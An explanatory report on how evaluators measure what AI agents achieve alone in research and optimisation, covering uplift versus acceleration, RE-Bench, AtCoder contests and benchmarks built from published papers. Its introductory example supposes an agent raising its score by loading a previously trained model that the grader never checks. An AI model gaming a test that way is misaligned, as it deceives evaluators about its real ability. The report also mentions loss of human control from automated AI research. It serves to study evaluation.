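# Measuring what AI systems contribute to scientific discovery and optimisation on their own

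## What counts as a standalone contribution, and why it is hard to measure

A standalone contribution to research is a result that an AI system reaches with no human help between receiving a task and handing in an answer. The result may be a faster program, a proof, a better way to train a model or a whole scientific paper. Most attempts to measure such contributions concern AI research itself, which AI companies want to automate with their own models. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers, who thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas and expected coding to be automated first. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few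 days. Because humans direct the work, this description does not show how much of the result the AI supplied.

### A small example

Suppose a script trains a small language model to a fixed accuracy in ten minutes, and someone asks an AI to make it faster. A language model alone only produces text. To work on the script, it needs a scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a search procedure for picking what to try next. An agent is a model running in a loop with such tools, so it can write code, run experiments and act on the results. The budget limits the run's elapsed time, computing hardware, money or model tokens (the word fragments AI companies use to meter their models' work). Here it might be eight hours on one graphics processor and $50 of tokens. The run is standalone if nobody helps the agent between the task statement and the final submission.

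When the eight hours are up, a grading program runs the new script, which takes 400 seconds instead of 600. Whether that is impressive depends on the human baseline, the human result used for comparison. This could be an engineer's attempt within the same eight hours, a published result or the record from a public contest. Test designers often also prepare a reference solution, which is strong and fixes a point on the scoring scale. If theirs takes 300 seconds, the agent has found two thirds of the known savings. The designers may also let the agent try five times and keep the fastest script. Researchers call this best-of-k, where k is the number of independent attempts, and do it to use a larger budget.

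The 400 seconds could also be misleading. The model's training data may have included a blog post on how to speed up this script, which would be contamination. Or the agent may have noticed that the grader never checks where the trained model came from, and loaded one that someone had trained earlier. That would be cheating, which means raising a score by exploiting flaws in the test or breaking its rules.

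*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) defines such a task as a triple (R, T, g). R is a repository of starter code, T describes the goal and constraints, and g is a grader that scores the agent's final files. A budget B may limit the run. One task concerns how a language model splits up materials-science text, and allows 12 hours and $10 of model use. The triple doesn't include the agent, so anyone can test another model or scaffold on the same task. But humans wrote R, T and g, so the agent works alone only after someone else has decided what is worth improving and how to measure the improvement.

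### Standalone work, uplift and acceleration

An AI system that saves 200 seconds on its own makes a standalone contribution, which is different from helping an engineer. Uplift is how much faster or better people work with AI than without it, or with one model than with another. Acceleration is how much sooner a whole company or field reaches its next advance. People often cite evidence about one of these as if it applied to the others.

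An AI can give researchers large uplift even if it fails at research on its own. The forum post *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that engineering chores take up researchers' time, that companies have obvious ways to train models on those chores, and that automating them looks easier than automating the full research process. Findings at Anthropic in autumn 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, are consistent with this argument. According to a summary by Globaia, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, mainly because AI was helping researchers, but AI working entirely alone was not yet producing major advances on the parts of model training that matter most. The post's title is too strong, though, because an agent that finished whole projects alone would surely raise uplift too, so a failed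 standalone run is at least weak evidence about uplift.

Uplift is also more than one number, because people change what they do once they have AI. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value from it, and they distinguish uplift on old tasks, uplift in value and uplift on new tasks. Take a worker who splits each day evenly between two kinds of task, and an AI that makes one kind five times faster:

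- The old day's work now takes 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6 of a day. Uplift on old tasks is 1/0.6, or +67%.
- If the worker still splits the day evenly, the new day's output would have taken 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 days without AI. Uplift on new tasks is +200%.
- If value is the square root of the product of the two outputs (which keeps the even split optimal), it rises by a factor of √5. Uplift in value is +124%.

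By the figures in a worked example from METR (2026), a researcher who truthfully reports doing three days' work in one may be producing a little over twice the value. In a survey of AI tool users, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, partly because AI leads people to take on extra tasks that were not worth doing before.

Estimating acceleration from uplift requires a model of the other inputs to research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double a company's overall progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training hardware. If hardware grows only as fast as before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If they used to supply half the progress, they must now improve three times as fast (1 + 1 becomes 3 + 1). Finding better algorithms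 takes experiments as well as people. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour when that computing power stays fixed. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast then requires researchers to work four to nine times faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses at about five times for the same doubling, and disputes an estimate by Anthropic that implied something like forty times. These numbers are all uncertain, but they all put acceleration well below uplift.

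A stage that AI cannot speed up at all is a harder limit. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan invoke Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the slowest component eventually limits the speed of the whole. If AI makes half of a project a hundred times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the project takes 0.505 of its former time, which is just under twice as fast.

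### Optimisation and discovery

How hard a stage is to automate depends a great deal on whether anyone can score the results. Speeding up the script is a verifiable task, meaning that a program can score the result quickly and reliably. It is also an open-ended optimisation task, meaning that the score measures how good the solution is and no particular score counts as finished. Discovery may require finding the question, the method and the test of success. For example, there is no ready-made way to score answers to "Why does this model learn so little from long documents?" As Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) put it in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents cannot "hill-climb" their way to a set of hypotheses, to a decision about what evidence would settle a question, or to the recognition that an approach has failed.

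Discovery and optimisation overlap, since lowering a running time may take an algorithm nobody has thought of. Some discoveries in mathematics can also be graded automatically, because a computer can check a formal proof even when no human knew the method in advance. But the check doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving, and many proofs are written in ordinary prose rather than a formal language. OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model in October 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026).

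*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: generating and prioritising ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Running experiments is the easiest stage to score, because jobs either finish or crash and computers log the resources used. Designing them includes writing code and gathering data. Software tests can check that the code works, but hardly that the experiment answers the question. In analysis, a program can recompute an average but cannot reliably judge whether the conclusion follows from it. Most ideas can be scored only after someone has tried them. The paper cites work in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes outperforming human experts, but someone had already supplied the ideas and the benchmarks.

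Chan and colleagues add that existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering, so high scores on them are weak evidence about the stage where research begins. This matters because agents' abilities vary with the kind of work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) finds that, in areas where progress is easy to verify, agents can complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but that they are significantly weaker where the work calls for strategic judgment.

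### Why measurement is difficult

Research has no answer key, so evaluators usually rely on expert opinion. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to blind peer review, but reviewers often disagree. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice had two separate committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. An acceptance is also hard to interpret without knowing how many papers were submitted, because a developer can produce many with little effort and announce only the one that was accepted. Having experts grade the work directly avoids that problem but takes up the experts' time. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated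 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the evaluations useful, though this result depends on the judgment of one organisation's staff.

Any problem with a known answer may already be in the training data. Garikaparthi and colleagues drew their tasks from 2025 conference papers, published after the likely training cutoff of widely used models, and removed each paper's method from its code. This works only until new models are trained on more recent text, and an agent with web access can look the paper up anyway. Questions based on unpublished research are safer but scarce, and each one loses this advantage once the paper is published.

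Long runs are expensive, so samples are small. Garikaparthi and colleagues started from 1,387 candidate papers, ended with five tasks, and ran their main agent three times on each. It beat the starting methods in one of the 15 runs. Even if those runs are treated as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends from about 0.2% to 32%. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent six days and $3,000 of model use, and could study only two papers, partly because grading also took experts days. Human baselines are expensive too. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, assuming anyone suitable would take a month off work to do it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, but had measured human times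 for only five and estimated the rest. Even measured times can make people look faster than they are, because METR averages the successful human attempts and leaves out the failures, as ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*.

A fair comparison between the engineer and the agent is also hard to define, because they could be given equal time, equal money or equal use of the graphics processor, and each would test something different. If each has eight hours to work on the script, the agent may get through hundreds of variants while the engineer tries a dozen and thinks between them. Agents can also run in parallel, so elapsed time is a poor measure of effort. Even with a generous budget, an agent may not use it all. Both main runs by Kirgis and colleagues ended with less than half of the model budget spent, although the agents could see their usage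 and were encouraged to use the rest. A low score from such a run may reflect poor management of resources more than a lack of technical skill, but that distinction may not matter for predicting what the agent would do unsupervised.

An AI system's contribution is hard to separate from human help, because people pick the problem, write the starter code and decide which runs to publish. Intology reports that a major language-research conference accepted a paper produced by its AI system Zochi in 2025, but humans helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the referees. The distinction is even less clear for work inside companies. OpenAI counts the delegated tasks that agents complete without anyone stepping in, and The Rundown AI notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement. Anthropic counts work that its model Claude "led", meaning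 Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. These two measures count different things, and neither counts standalone runs in the strict sense.

Human baselines are now hard to separate from AI too. The forum post *cyborg evals* argues that engineers have come to depend on AI so heavily that an unaided engineer today would be slower than one from before language models. If so, a baseline collected now under a no-AI rule would make agents look better than an older baseline would. Allowing AI doesn't solve the problem, because the agent would then be compared with a person using an agent. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that many developers run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time any one task takes much less informative in studies of uplift.

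Every score measures a model and its scaffold together. When METR moved its tests from one evaluation system to another, two of the five models it compared scored significantly higher on the old one, and METR suspects the scaffold caused the difference. The estimated length of task GPT-4o could complete, measured by how long the task takes a human, was 9.2 minutes on the old system and 6.0 on the new. Across the newer task suite, the differences were very minor. Kirgis and colleagues checked for a scaffold effect by repeating one of their projects with a second model in its own developer's scaffold, and they saw nearly all the same failures. This suggests the failures weren't specific to one scaffold, but a better scaffold might still prevent them, so measured performance is a lower bound on what the model could do.

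Finally, tests stop distinguishing between models as the models improve. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. Leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the test can measure almost no further improvement. METR's suite, which rates models by how long their tasks take humans, became imprecise once Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks. METR's estimate for that model was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still say, in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Optimisation tasks stay useful for longer because they have no maximum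 score. But the hardware limits how fast the script can run, and as agents and experts both approach that limit, their scores converge.

### Why the answer matters

AI companies have tied safety precautions to the automation of AI research. Wijk, Lin and colleagues cite this in *RE-Bench* as one reason for building an early test that compared agents directly with human experts. According to Cotra, Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that is met when overall capabilities progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation is the plausible cause. Because this threshold concerns acceleration, no standalone test could show that a company has crossed it, though Chan and colleagues treat capability tests as leading indicators that automation is possible. They also worry about oversight, because agents that produce more code and experiments give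 people more to check, possibly with fewer people left who understand the work.

Experts disagree about how much is at stake. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), records that some observers expect fully automated AI research, which could rapidly increase capabilities and lead to a loss of human control. Others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. Standalone runs bear on that dispute because an ordinary tool does not finish a research project by itself.

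### The kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on the question, and they have different weaknesses. For example, data from inside companies comes closest to real research, but outsiders can seldom check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

| Kind of evidence | What it could show | What it leaves open |
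|---|---|---|
| Timed experiments with human participants | Whether agents or experts get further on the same task in the same time | Projects longer than participants will stay for |
| Tests against published results | Whether an agent can match what specialists achieved | Whether the model had already seen the answer |
| Optimisation contests with a public record | Whether agents can improve on work that many skilled people have already refined | Whether the skill carries over to other problems |
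| Tests of whole research projects | Whether an agent can choose a method and judge its own findings | How far the result depends on a few projects and graders |
| Solved open problems | That an AI reached a result no human had | How many attempts failed, and how much people helped |
| Data from inside AI companies | Uplift and acceleration in real research | What the AI would have achieved alone |

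## Timed experiments comparing AI agents with human experts

The most direct way to compare an agent with a human expert is to give both the same task, hardware and number of hours. METR did this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning tasks, and later timed comparisons mostly follow its pattern. One task resembles the earlier example of the slow script. Participants get a program that fine-tunes a language model, meaning it trains an existing model further on new data, and must make the program run faster without changing its output.

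### The RE-Bench experiment

| Task | What participants have to do | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning script | Make the script faster without changing its results | Running time |
| Graphics-processor program | Write fast low-level code that computes a kind of running total | Running time |
| Damaged model | Repair a language model after someone has scrambled its embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers | Prediction error on ordinary text |
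| Scaling law | Use small experiments to predict the best settings for a much larger training run | How good the predicted settings are |
| Restricted model | Build a model that fills in missing words, without using division or exponentials | Prediction error |
| Question answering | Turn GPT-2, a small model from 2019, into a usable chatbot through reinforcement learning | How often another model prefers its answers |
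| Contest programming | Write a scaffold that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming problems in the language Rust | Share of problems solved |

All seven are open-ended optimisation tasks. Participants start from a working but mediocre solution and can keep improving it until the time runs out. They can check their score as they work on every task except the scaling-law one.

METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts, or about ten attempts per task. It recruited the experts through its staff's professional networks and its own hiring process, and among graduate students in machine learning. Experts and agents used the same kind of machine, with up to six H100s (then the standard high-end graphics processor for training AI models), depending on the task.

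In 82% of the attempts, the expert scored above zero, which means improving on the starting solution. In 24%, the expert matched or beat METR's reference solution, which has a score of one. So in about 13 of the 71 attempts, a well-qualified person spent a working day without making a measurable improvement. This spread is useful because the scores could hardly have separated a good agent from a poor one if every expert had quickly reached the reference solution, or if none had improved on the starting one.

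It also affects what "human level" means here, because the human result is an average over all these people, including those who made no progress. An agent that equals this average has done as well as a typical expert does in a day on an unfamiliar problem, which is a much lower bar than matching what the best expert does in a day.

The strongest agents in the experiment used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. METR ran these models in two scaffolds. One was its own fairly simple loop. The other was AIDE, a program that keeps a tree of candidate solutions and selects which branch to develop next.

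### How an agent spends 32 hours

These agents were bad at using a long stretch of time. They tended to hold on to wrong assumptions, and to work around problems that their own earlier steps had caused. An agent in that state gains little from six more hours, whereas a fresh start at least throws the mistakes away. METR therefore let agents spend large budgets as best-of-k, with many short attempts instead of one long one. For a budget of 32 hours it works like this:

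1. Fix the length of an attempt, say half an hour. The budget then pays for 64 attempts.
2. Start every attempt from the original files, with no memory of the others.
3. Score all 64 final submissions.
4. Keep the highest score and discard the rest.

The same 32 hours could be split into 16 two-hour attempts or four eight-hour ones. Attempts can run in parallel, so 64 half-hour attempts on 64 machines could finish in half an hour.

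Evaluators can estimate a best-of-k score without repeating the full procedure many times. They collect a pool of attempts, take every possible group of k, and average the best scores from those groups. Suppose five attempts score 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. Among the ten possible pairs, the better score is 0.9 in four, 0.4 in three, 0.2 in two and 0 in one, so the best-of-2 estimate is 0.52. The average single attempt scores only 0.3, and most of the gain over that average comes from the one run that scored 0.9.

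Splitting the time into short, separate attempts affects the shape of the agent's curve. Suppose one half-hour attempt in twenty finds a certain trick. The agent then has a 19% chance of finding it in two hours, 56% in eight hours and 96% in 32 hours, after which more time adds almost nothing. But an improvement that takes three hours of connected work will never come from half-hour attempts, however many the agent makes. The curve therefore climbs quickly while there are lucky finds left and then flattens, and some of that flattening comes from the restarts rather than from any limit on the model's knowledge.

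Best-of-k also assumes that somebody can tell which attempt is best. This holds for most RE-Bench tasks, because an agent could check the scores itself and submit the best attempt. But on the scaling-law task nobody sees the score until the end, so best-of-k gives the agent credit for a choice it could not have made in practice.

The human results beyond eight hours come from the same method. For the 32-hour result, METR took groups of four eight-hour attempts and kept the best of each group; no expert worked on a task for 32 hours. This is closer to hiring four people for a day than one person for four days. I expect the two would give different results, but it isn't obvious which would be better. One person could build on the previous day's work, while four people bring different ideas and a better chance that one of them is exceptional. The data are also limited. With ten attempts at a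 task, the best one appears in 40% of all possible groups of four, so one unusually good attempt changes the estimate a lot.

### The crossover

The best agents scored four times as high as the experts with a total of two hours per task. The experts scored slightly higher than the best agents with eight hours, and twice as high with 32 hours.

The agents led early because they could write and test solutions more than ten times faster than the experts, and an expert new to a problem spends much of the first two hours reading code and waiting for a first training run. The factor of four also makes the lead sound larger than it is, because scores count from the starting solution. A score of 0.2 is four times a score of 0.05 but still far below the reference solution's score.

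On the graphics-processor task, an agent wrote a faster program than any of the experts did, so a lack of knowledge was not obviously what held the agents back. Repeated attempts should work well on this kind of problem because the program is short enough for a model to write in one go, and a test immediately shows whether it is faster. Overall, experts gained more from extra time, which suggests that they were better at learning from one experiment what to try next.

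The eight-hour result depends on the experts and tasks in this study, so it isn't a general boundary between AI and human ability. The experts were new to these tasks. Someone who had maintained the fine-tuning script for a year wouldn't need to read it first, so the agents' early lead would shrink and the curves would cross sooner. The sample is also small, and all seven tasks have clear goals and mostly quick feedback. Real research projects often have neither, and may last for months. There is also little evidence about how experts improve after the first day, because METR had no data from longer attempts.

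The agents are also two years out of date. METR later added the RE-Bench tasks to the suite it uses to measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.6 can probably do a typical eight-hour task. But time horizons are calculated by scoring each attempt as a success or a failure, so they can't show where the human and agent curves would cross today. Programming contests are a better guide to how agents and humans now compare, because they regularly set new problems and attract strong human competitors.

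### Live contests on optimisation problems

AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs the AtCoder Heuristic Contests on problems for which finding a perfect answer is impractical. The contests last from four hours to two weeks. According to Sakana AI, a company that enters its own agent in them, each contest attracts about 1,000 programmers, including people who solve industrial optimisation problems for a living.

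In one past problem, contestants received a large set of deliveries on a map. They had to write a program that chose a fixed number of deliveries and planned a route that visited each pickup point before its drop-off point. Shorter routes scored better. Contestants have hours or days to write such a program, but the program gets very little computing time, so both a cleverer search and faster code can raise the score.

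Contests fill some of the gaps in RE-Bench. The human competitors include some of the best in the world, they compete for prizes and reputation, and nobody has seen the problem before. But the programs are small, and contestants don't train models or run long experiments. Contests also don't equalise resources as METR did, since a person with a laptop may be competing against a system that makes thousands of calls to a language model.

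Sakana AI's agent, ALE-Agent, came 21st among more than 1,000 human participants in a May 2025 contest, the company reports in *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. That year's AtCoder World Tour Finals were a harder test, because only 12 leading programmers competed in the heuristic division. An OpenAI model worked alone for ten hours under the same rules as the humans and came second, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. It led for most of the contest, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it near the end.

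GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025) gives the final scores as about 1.81 trillion points for Dębiak and 1.65 trillion for the model, a margin of 9.5%. This margin is hard to interpret because the points depend on a formula that the organisers chose for that one problem, so it could represent ten minutes of work or several days. The AI led early and Dębiak overtook it later, which resembles the RE-Bench curves, but this was a single contest.

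### What $1,300 bought in four hours

ALE-Agent first won a contest on 14 December 2025, when it finished ahead of 804 human participants in the four-hour AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058. Sakana AI has published enough detail about the run to show why it won.

In the problem, machines produce apples, other machines build those machines, and so on up a hierarchy. Contestants had to write a program that decides which machines to upgrade, and in what order, over 500 steps. Early investment compounds, so a plan that starts with the wrong type of machine is hard to fix by changing one step at a time.

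The problem's author expected contestants to compare broad investment plans first, then refine the promising ones with simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse plan to avoid getting stuck. ALE-Agent also built an initial plan and refined it by annealing, but it added moves that rebuilt large parts of the plan at once, so the search could undo a bad early choice. It also gave machines not yet running a provisional value and put a lot of effort into making the simulation fast.

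The agent submitted nothing for the first two hours, then went straight to first place. It briefly competed closely with the eventual runner-up, then retook the lead after about two and a half hours and kept it. During the contest it made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro, a combined rate of about 20 a minute. The calls cost roughly $1,300 in total.

ALE-Agent generates many programs in parallel, summarises what it has learned from the results, and uses the summary when writing the next programs. A good idea from one attempt can therefore be used in another, unlike in best-of-k sampling, where the attempts are independent. Sakana AI thinks this mechanism was important, but says it hasn't yet worked out which parts of the design mattered most.

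Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be difficult for language models because a good solution seemed to need insight from experimenting. After reading the logs, Nochide found that this insight had not appeared, and judged that humans were still better at initial planning. The agent, which needed thousands of model calls, had won by trying a vast number of promising variations and finding an annealing method that Nochide had not anticipated. The result is therefore difficult to classify as either brute force or insight.

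One win also overstates the agent's general ability. ALE-Agent enters contests under a public account, so its weaker results are visible too. Sakana AI calculates that its overall rating would put it 66th among active contestants. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests at AtCoder, said that the agent had usually chosen methods within the range the problem setters expected and had done well through strong implementation, especially in short contests. Sakana AI lists tasks lasting several days as an area for improvement.

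### The 2026 finals

AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) describes a two-day contest in which human contestants and OpenAI's agent worked on a single problem. Contestants had to wait at least five minutes between submissions and could not submit between 22:00 and 08:00. The five-minute wait stops an agent from getting rapid feedback from the official grader, though it can still run its own tests. AtCoder offered 600,000 yen on top of the first prize if the winner also beat OpenAI's agent.

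Nobody collected it. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers had picked a problem meant to favour humans, but that Dębiak said OpenAI had "completely demolished" them. He guessed that humans would need at least a few more days to match the AI's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. His guess is rough, but it is more informative than a margin in points because it expresses the gap in working time.

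In RE-Bench, people had overtaken the agents by the end of one working day. If that pattern still held, two days should have given people an even bigger advantage. The two-day result shows that more time no longer guarantees that top humans will catch up with agents on an optimisation problem. People may still overtake agents in machine learning research, where experiments are slower and feedback is poorer.

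The algorithm division, held the next day, may help explain why, although its problems have exact solutions and so it is not an optimisation contest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that after two hours, OpenAI's system had tried two of the five problems several times without solving them. It solved one at about the three-hour mark and the other later. Dębiak took this to mean that the AI no longer stays stuck whenever it fails to find a solution quickly. The agents of 2024 had benefited much less from extra time.

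OpenAI sponsored the finals in both years. This is less worrying than a company running its own benchmark, because AtCoder ran the contest and one of the world's best human competitors publicly described how badly the humans had lost. The missing information about resources is a bigger limitation. An OpenAI researcher described the 2026 system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for using more computation during the contest. Outsiders don't know how much computation that was, so they can't compare the system's efficiency with that of ALE-Agent's $1,300 run or a human contestant.

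### ALE-Bench, the offline version

Live contests happen on fixed dates, and each gives an agent a single chance. Sakana AI and AtCoder therefore built *ALE-Bench* (2025) from 40 past problems, so that developers can test any model at any time against the original human results. The contests lasted from four hours to 367 hours, or just over 15 days. Unlike RE-Bench, ALE-Bench therefore includes human results from periods much longer than a working day, although contestants in a two-week event don't work on it around the clock.

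The benchmark includes AtCoder's scoring programs and a copy of its computing environment. Without the copy, a faster machine could raise a program's score with no improvement in the method, because a program that completes more search steps before its time limit usually finds a better answer.

Models may have trained on solutions to old problems, because people discuss their solutions online after a contest. A high rank on a 2021 problem is therefore less convincing than the same rank in a live contest. ALE-Bench is more useful for comparing two scaffolds around the same model, because both would benefit from any solutions the model has memorised.

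### METR's experiment with human–AI teams

RE-Bench and the contests pit humans against AI, but most researchers now work with AI. The Decoder describes a sketch by METR that adds a hypothetical third curve, for humans and AI working together, to the usual curves for each alone. The combined curve should lie above both of the others if people choose well when to rely on the AI.

METR has since piloted a way to measure part of it. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, the same kind of problem as the first RE-Bench task. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

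The speed-up compares how long each group took to reach the same running time (8 divided by 4.4). Comparing final scores would be harder to interpret, because in optimisation tasks the first savings are usually easy and later ones get steadily harder. Cutting a script from 600 seconds to 400 may take an hour, while getting from 310 to 300 may take a day. A different target running time could give a different speed-up.

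The pilot measures uplift because a person took part in every run. Participants could choose an approach, reject a bad suggestion or notice that the model was repeating itself without making progress. Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the difference between the groups, apart from chance, to the models. The pilot estimates the uplift from Fable 5 relative to Opus 4.6, not relative to working without AI.

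Comparing two models in this way is useful because trials that compare AI with no AI have become hard to run. The people who rely on AI most are reluctant to take part, and METR (2026) concluded that one of its trials was probably missing data on the most active adopters. Higher expectations of AI seemed to be the main cause, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers also said they attempted different kinds of task once they had agents, which further distorts the results. In the new pilot, nobody has to give up AI, and everybody works on the same script.

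Fixing the task removes one of the ways people benefit from AI. Participants in the pilot could shift time between parts of the job, such as profiling the code and testing changes, but they couldn't drop the script for something more valuable. METR had earlier shown that, under its assumptions, uplift on old tasks is never greater than uplift in value. The figure of 1.8 could be too low or too high as a guide to participants' ordinary work, depending on how typical the script is. Code speedups are easy to test, and models tend to be good at tasks like that, so the figure could well be too high for research in general.

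Measuring active human time makes sense if researchers' attention is the scarce resource, but it leaves out the time an agent works while its user does something else. A model that can work unattended for longer would therefore score better on this measure even if it were no better at answering questions or suggesting ideas.

For that reason, the speed-up also can't be read as what the model would achieve alone. Measuring the participants' contribution would require giving each model the same script with no human involved and comparing the running times. If Fable 5 alone did as well as the participants who used it, the 1.8 figure would mostly reflect a difference between two agents. If it did much worse, the participants' judgment would account for part of the result, and more model calls might not make up for its absence.

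## Tests that use published human results as the baseline

Timed experiments need experts who are willing to take part. For RE-Bench, Wijk and colleagues needed them in only one field, machine learning. A similar experiment in protein biology or climate modelling would need a different group of specialists for almost every task. Most newer benchmarks avoid this by comparing the agent with a result that researchers have already published. This costs much less but sets a different standard. The RE-Bench experts were new to their tasks and had eight hours, while published results come from specialists who may have spent months on them.

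### Turning a paper into a task

The usual method is to take out a paper's main contribution and see whether an agent can come up with something as good:

1. Choose a paper with public data and a numerical claim to have beaten earlier methods.
2. Remove the authors' method, but keep the data and the scoring program.
3. Describe the goal without revealing how the authors reached it.
4. Give the agent a budget, then score its submission.
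5. Compare that score with the authors' score.

Removing the method is hard because traces of it can survive in processed data files or in comments. *NatureBench* (2026), from the company Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, keeps each file only if someone would need it to define the task, whatever method they used. This rule keeps raw measurements but excludes anything the published method's algorithm produced. AI agents did most of the sorting, and people confirmed the critical corrections.

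The choice of papers greatly narrows what a benchmark tests. NatureBench started with about 5,500 papers published in ten Nature-family journals between 2022 and 2025, and ended with 90 tasks. It excluded laboratory experiments, pure theory and papers that used machine learning only as an auxiliary tool. The tasks come from fields such as cell biology and molecular design, but nearly all the work is fitting models to scientific data, so a high score would be little evidence of whether an agent could plan a laboratory experiment.

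For ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues removed each paper's method from its code, then put it back into the cleaned code and confirmed that it still came close to the published score. Without this check, an agent might be judged against a score that nobody could reach in the test environment.

### What a published number leaves out

Papers report what worked, but seldom how many weeks the researchers spent, how many ideas they dropped, or how much computing those ideas used. If an agent matches a paper's result in 12 hours, it is therefore wrong to compare that time with the researchers' months of work. Some of those months went into noticing the problem, collecting the data and deciding what to measure, all of which the benchmark gives the agent at the start.

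Selection makes the published result harder to beat. Suppose ten teams try equally good methods on one dataset, so their scores differ only by luck, and the best score becomes the record. An AI agent with an equally good method then has only a one in eleven chance of beating that record. It would usually fall short without being any worse than the team that set it.

Other features make a published result easier to beat. Researchers often want to show that an idea works, and may stop once it clearly outperforms the alternatives, whereas the agent spends its whole budget raising one score. The agent may also be able to use pretrained models and software that did not exist when the researchers did their work. Because some features make the baseline easier to beat and others make it harder, and the sizes of these effects probably differ from paper to paper, there is no simple correction for them.

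An expert solution taken from a paper also can't improve during the test. In RE-Bench, the experts kept improving and so overtook the agents, but a published solution can't overtake an agent that has passed it. This kind of benchmark therefore can't show what the experts would have achieved with another day or with the same AI tools.

Published human results may come from older software or shorter runs, so benchmark designers can run the human method again on the agent's hardware. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) reports such a comparison for job-shop scheduling, which means deciding in what order a set of machines should carry out the steps of many jobs. Using open-source tools and their own code, agents found better schedules than the best published ones in three families of problems. On two of the problems, one of them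 a job shop with 100,000 operations, they did so in autonomous sessions without expert knowledge. The researchers also gave two commercial solvers, CP Optimizer and Hexaly, the same budget as the agents. On large problems with structure to exploit, the agents' programs could match or beat these solvers. The researchers warn that their choice of problems may have favoured one method.

The same study proved that eight published schedules are optimal, so no agent could have beaten them. Most machine learning benchmarks have no such proof, so a failure to beat the published score could mean that the agent was weak or that little improvement was possible.

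Rerunning a finished method equalises the computing used to run it, but not the effort spent inventing it. None of the benchmarks below limits the human authors to the agent's development time, and it is hard to see how one could.

### Early 2026: occasional wins

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 tasks from 17 machine learning papers. Each task combines a problem, a dataset and a measure of success. In one, the agent must build a model that judges how closely related two sentences are, scored by the correlation between the model's ranking of sentence pairs and the reference ranking. The best published score was 0.854, from 2024. Agents received the data and a description but no starting code, and had 24 hours on a single H200, a more powerful successor to the H100.

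The agents beat the best published result on four tasks and fell short on 16. The models included GPT-4o, o3-mini and gpt-oss-120b, which were already well behind the leading models when the benchmark came out in February 2026, so these scores are a poor guide to what agents could do even then. The human results date from 2020 to 2025, and the agents could use pretrained models from the internet, so some of the older records may have been easier to beat than they look.

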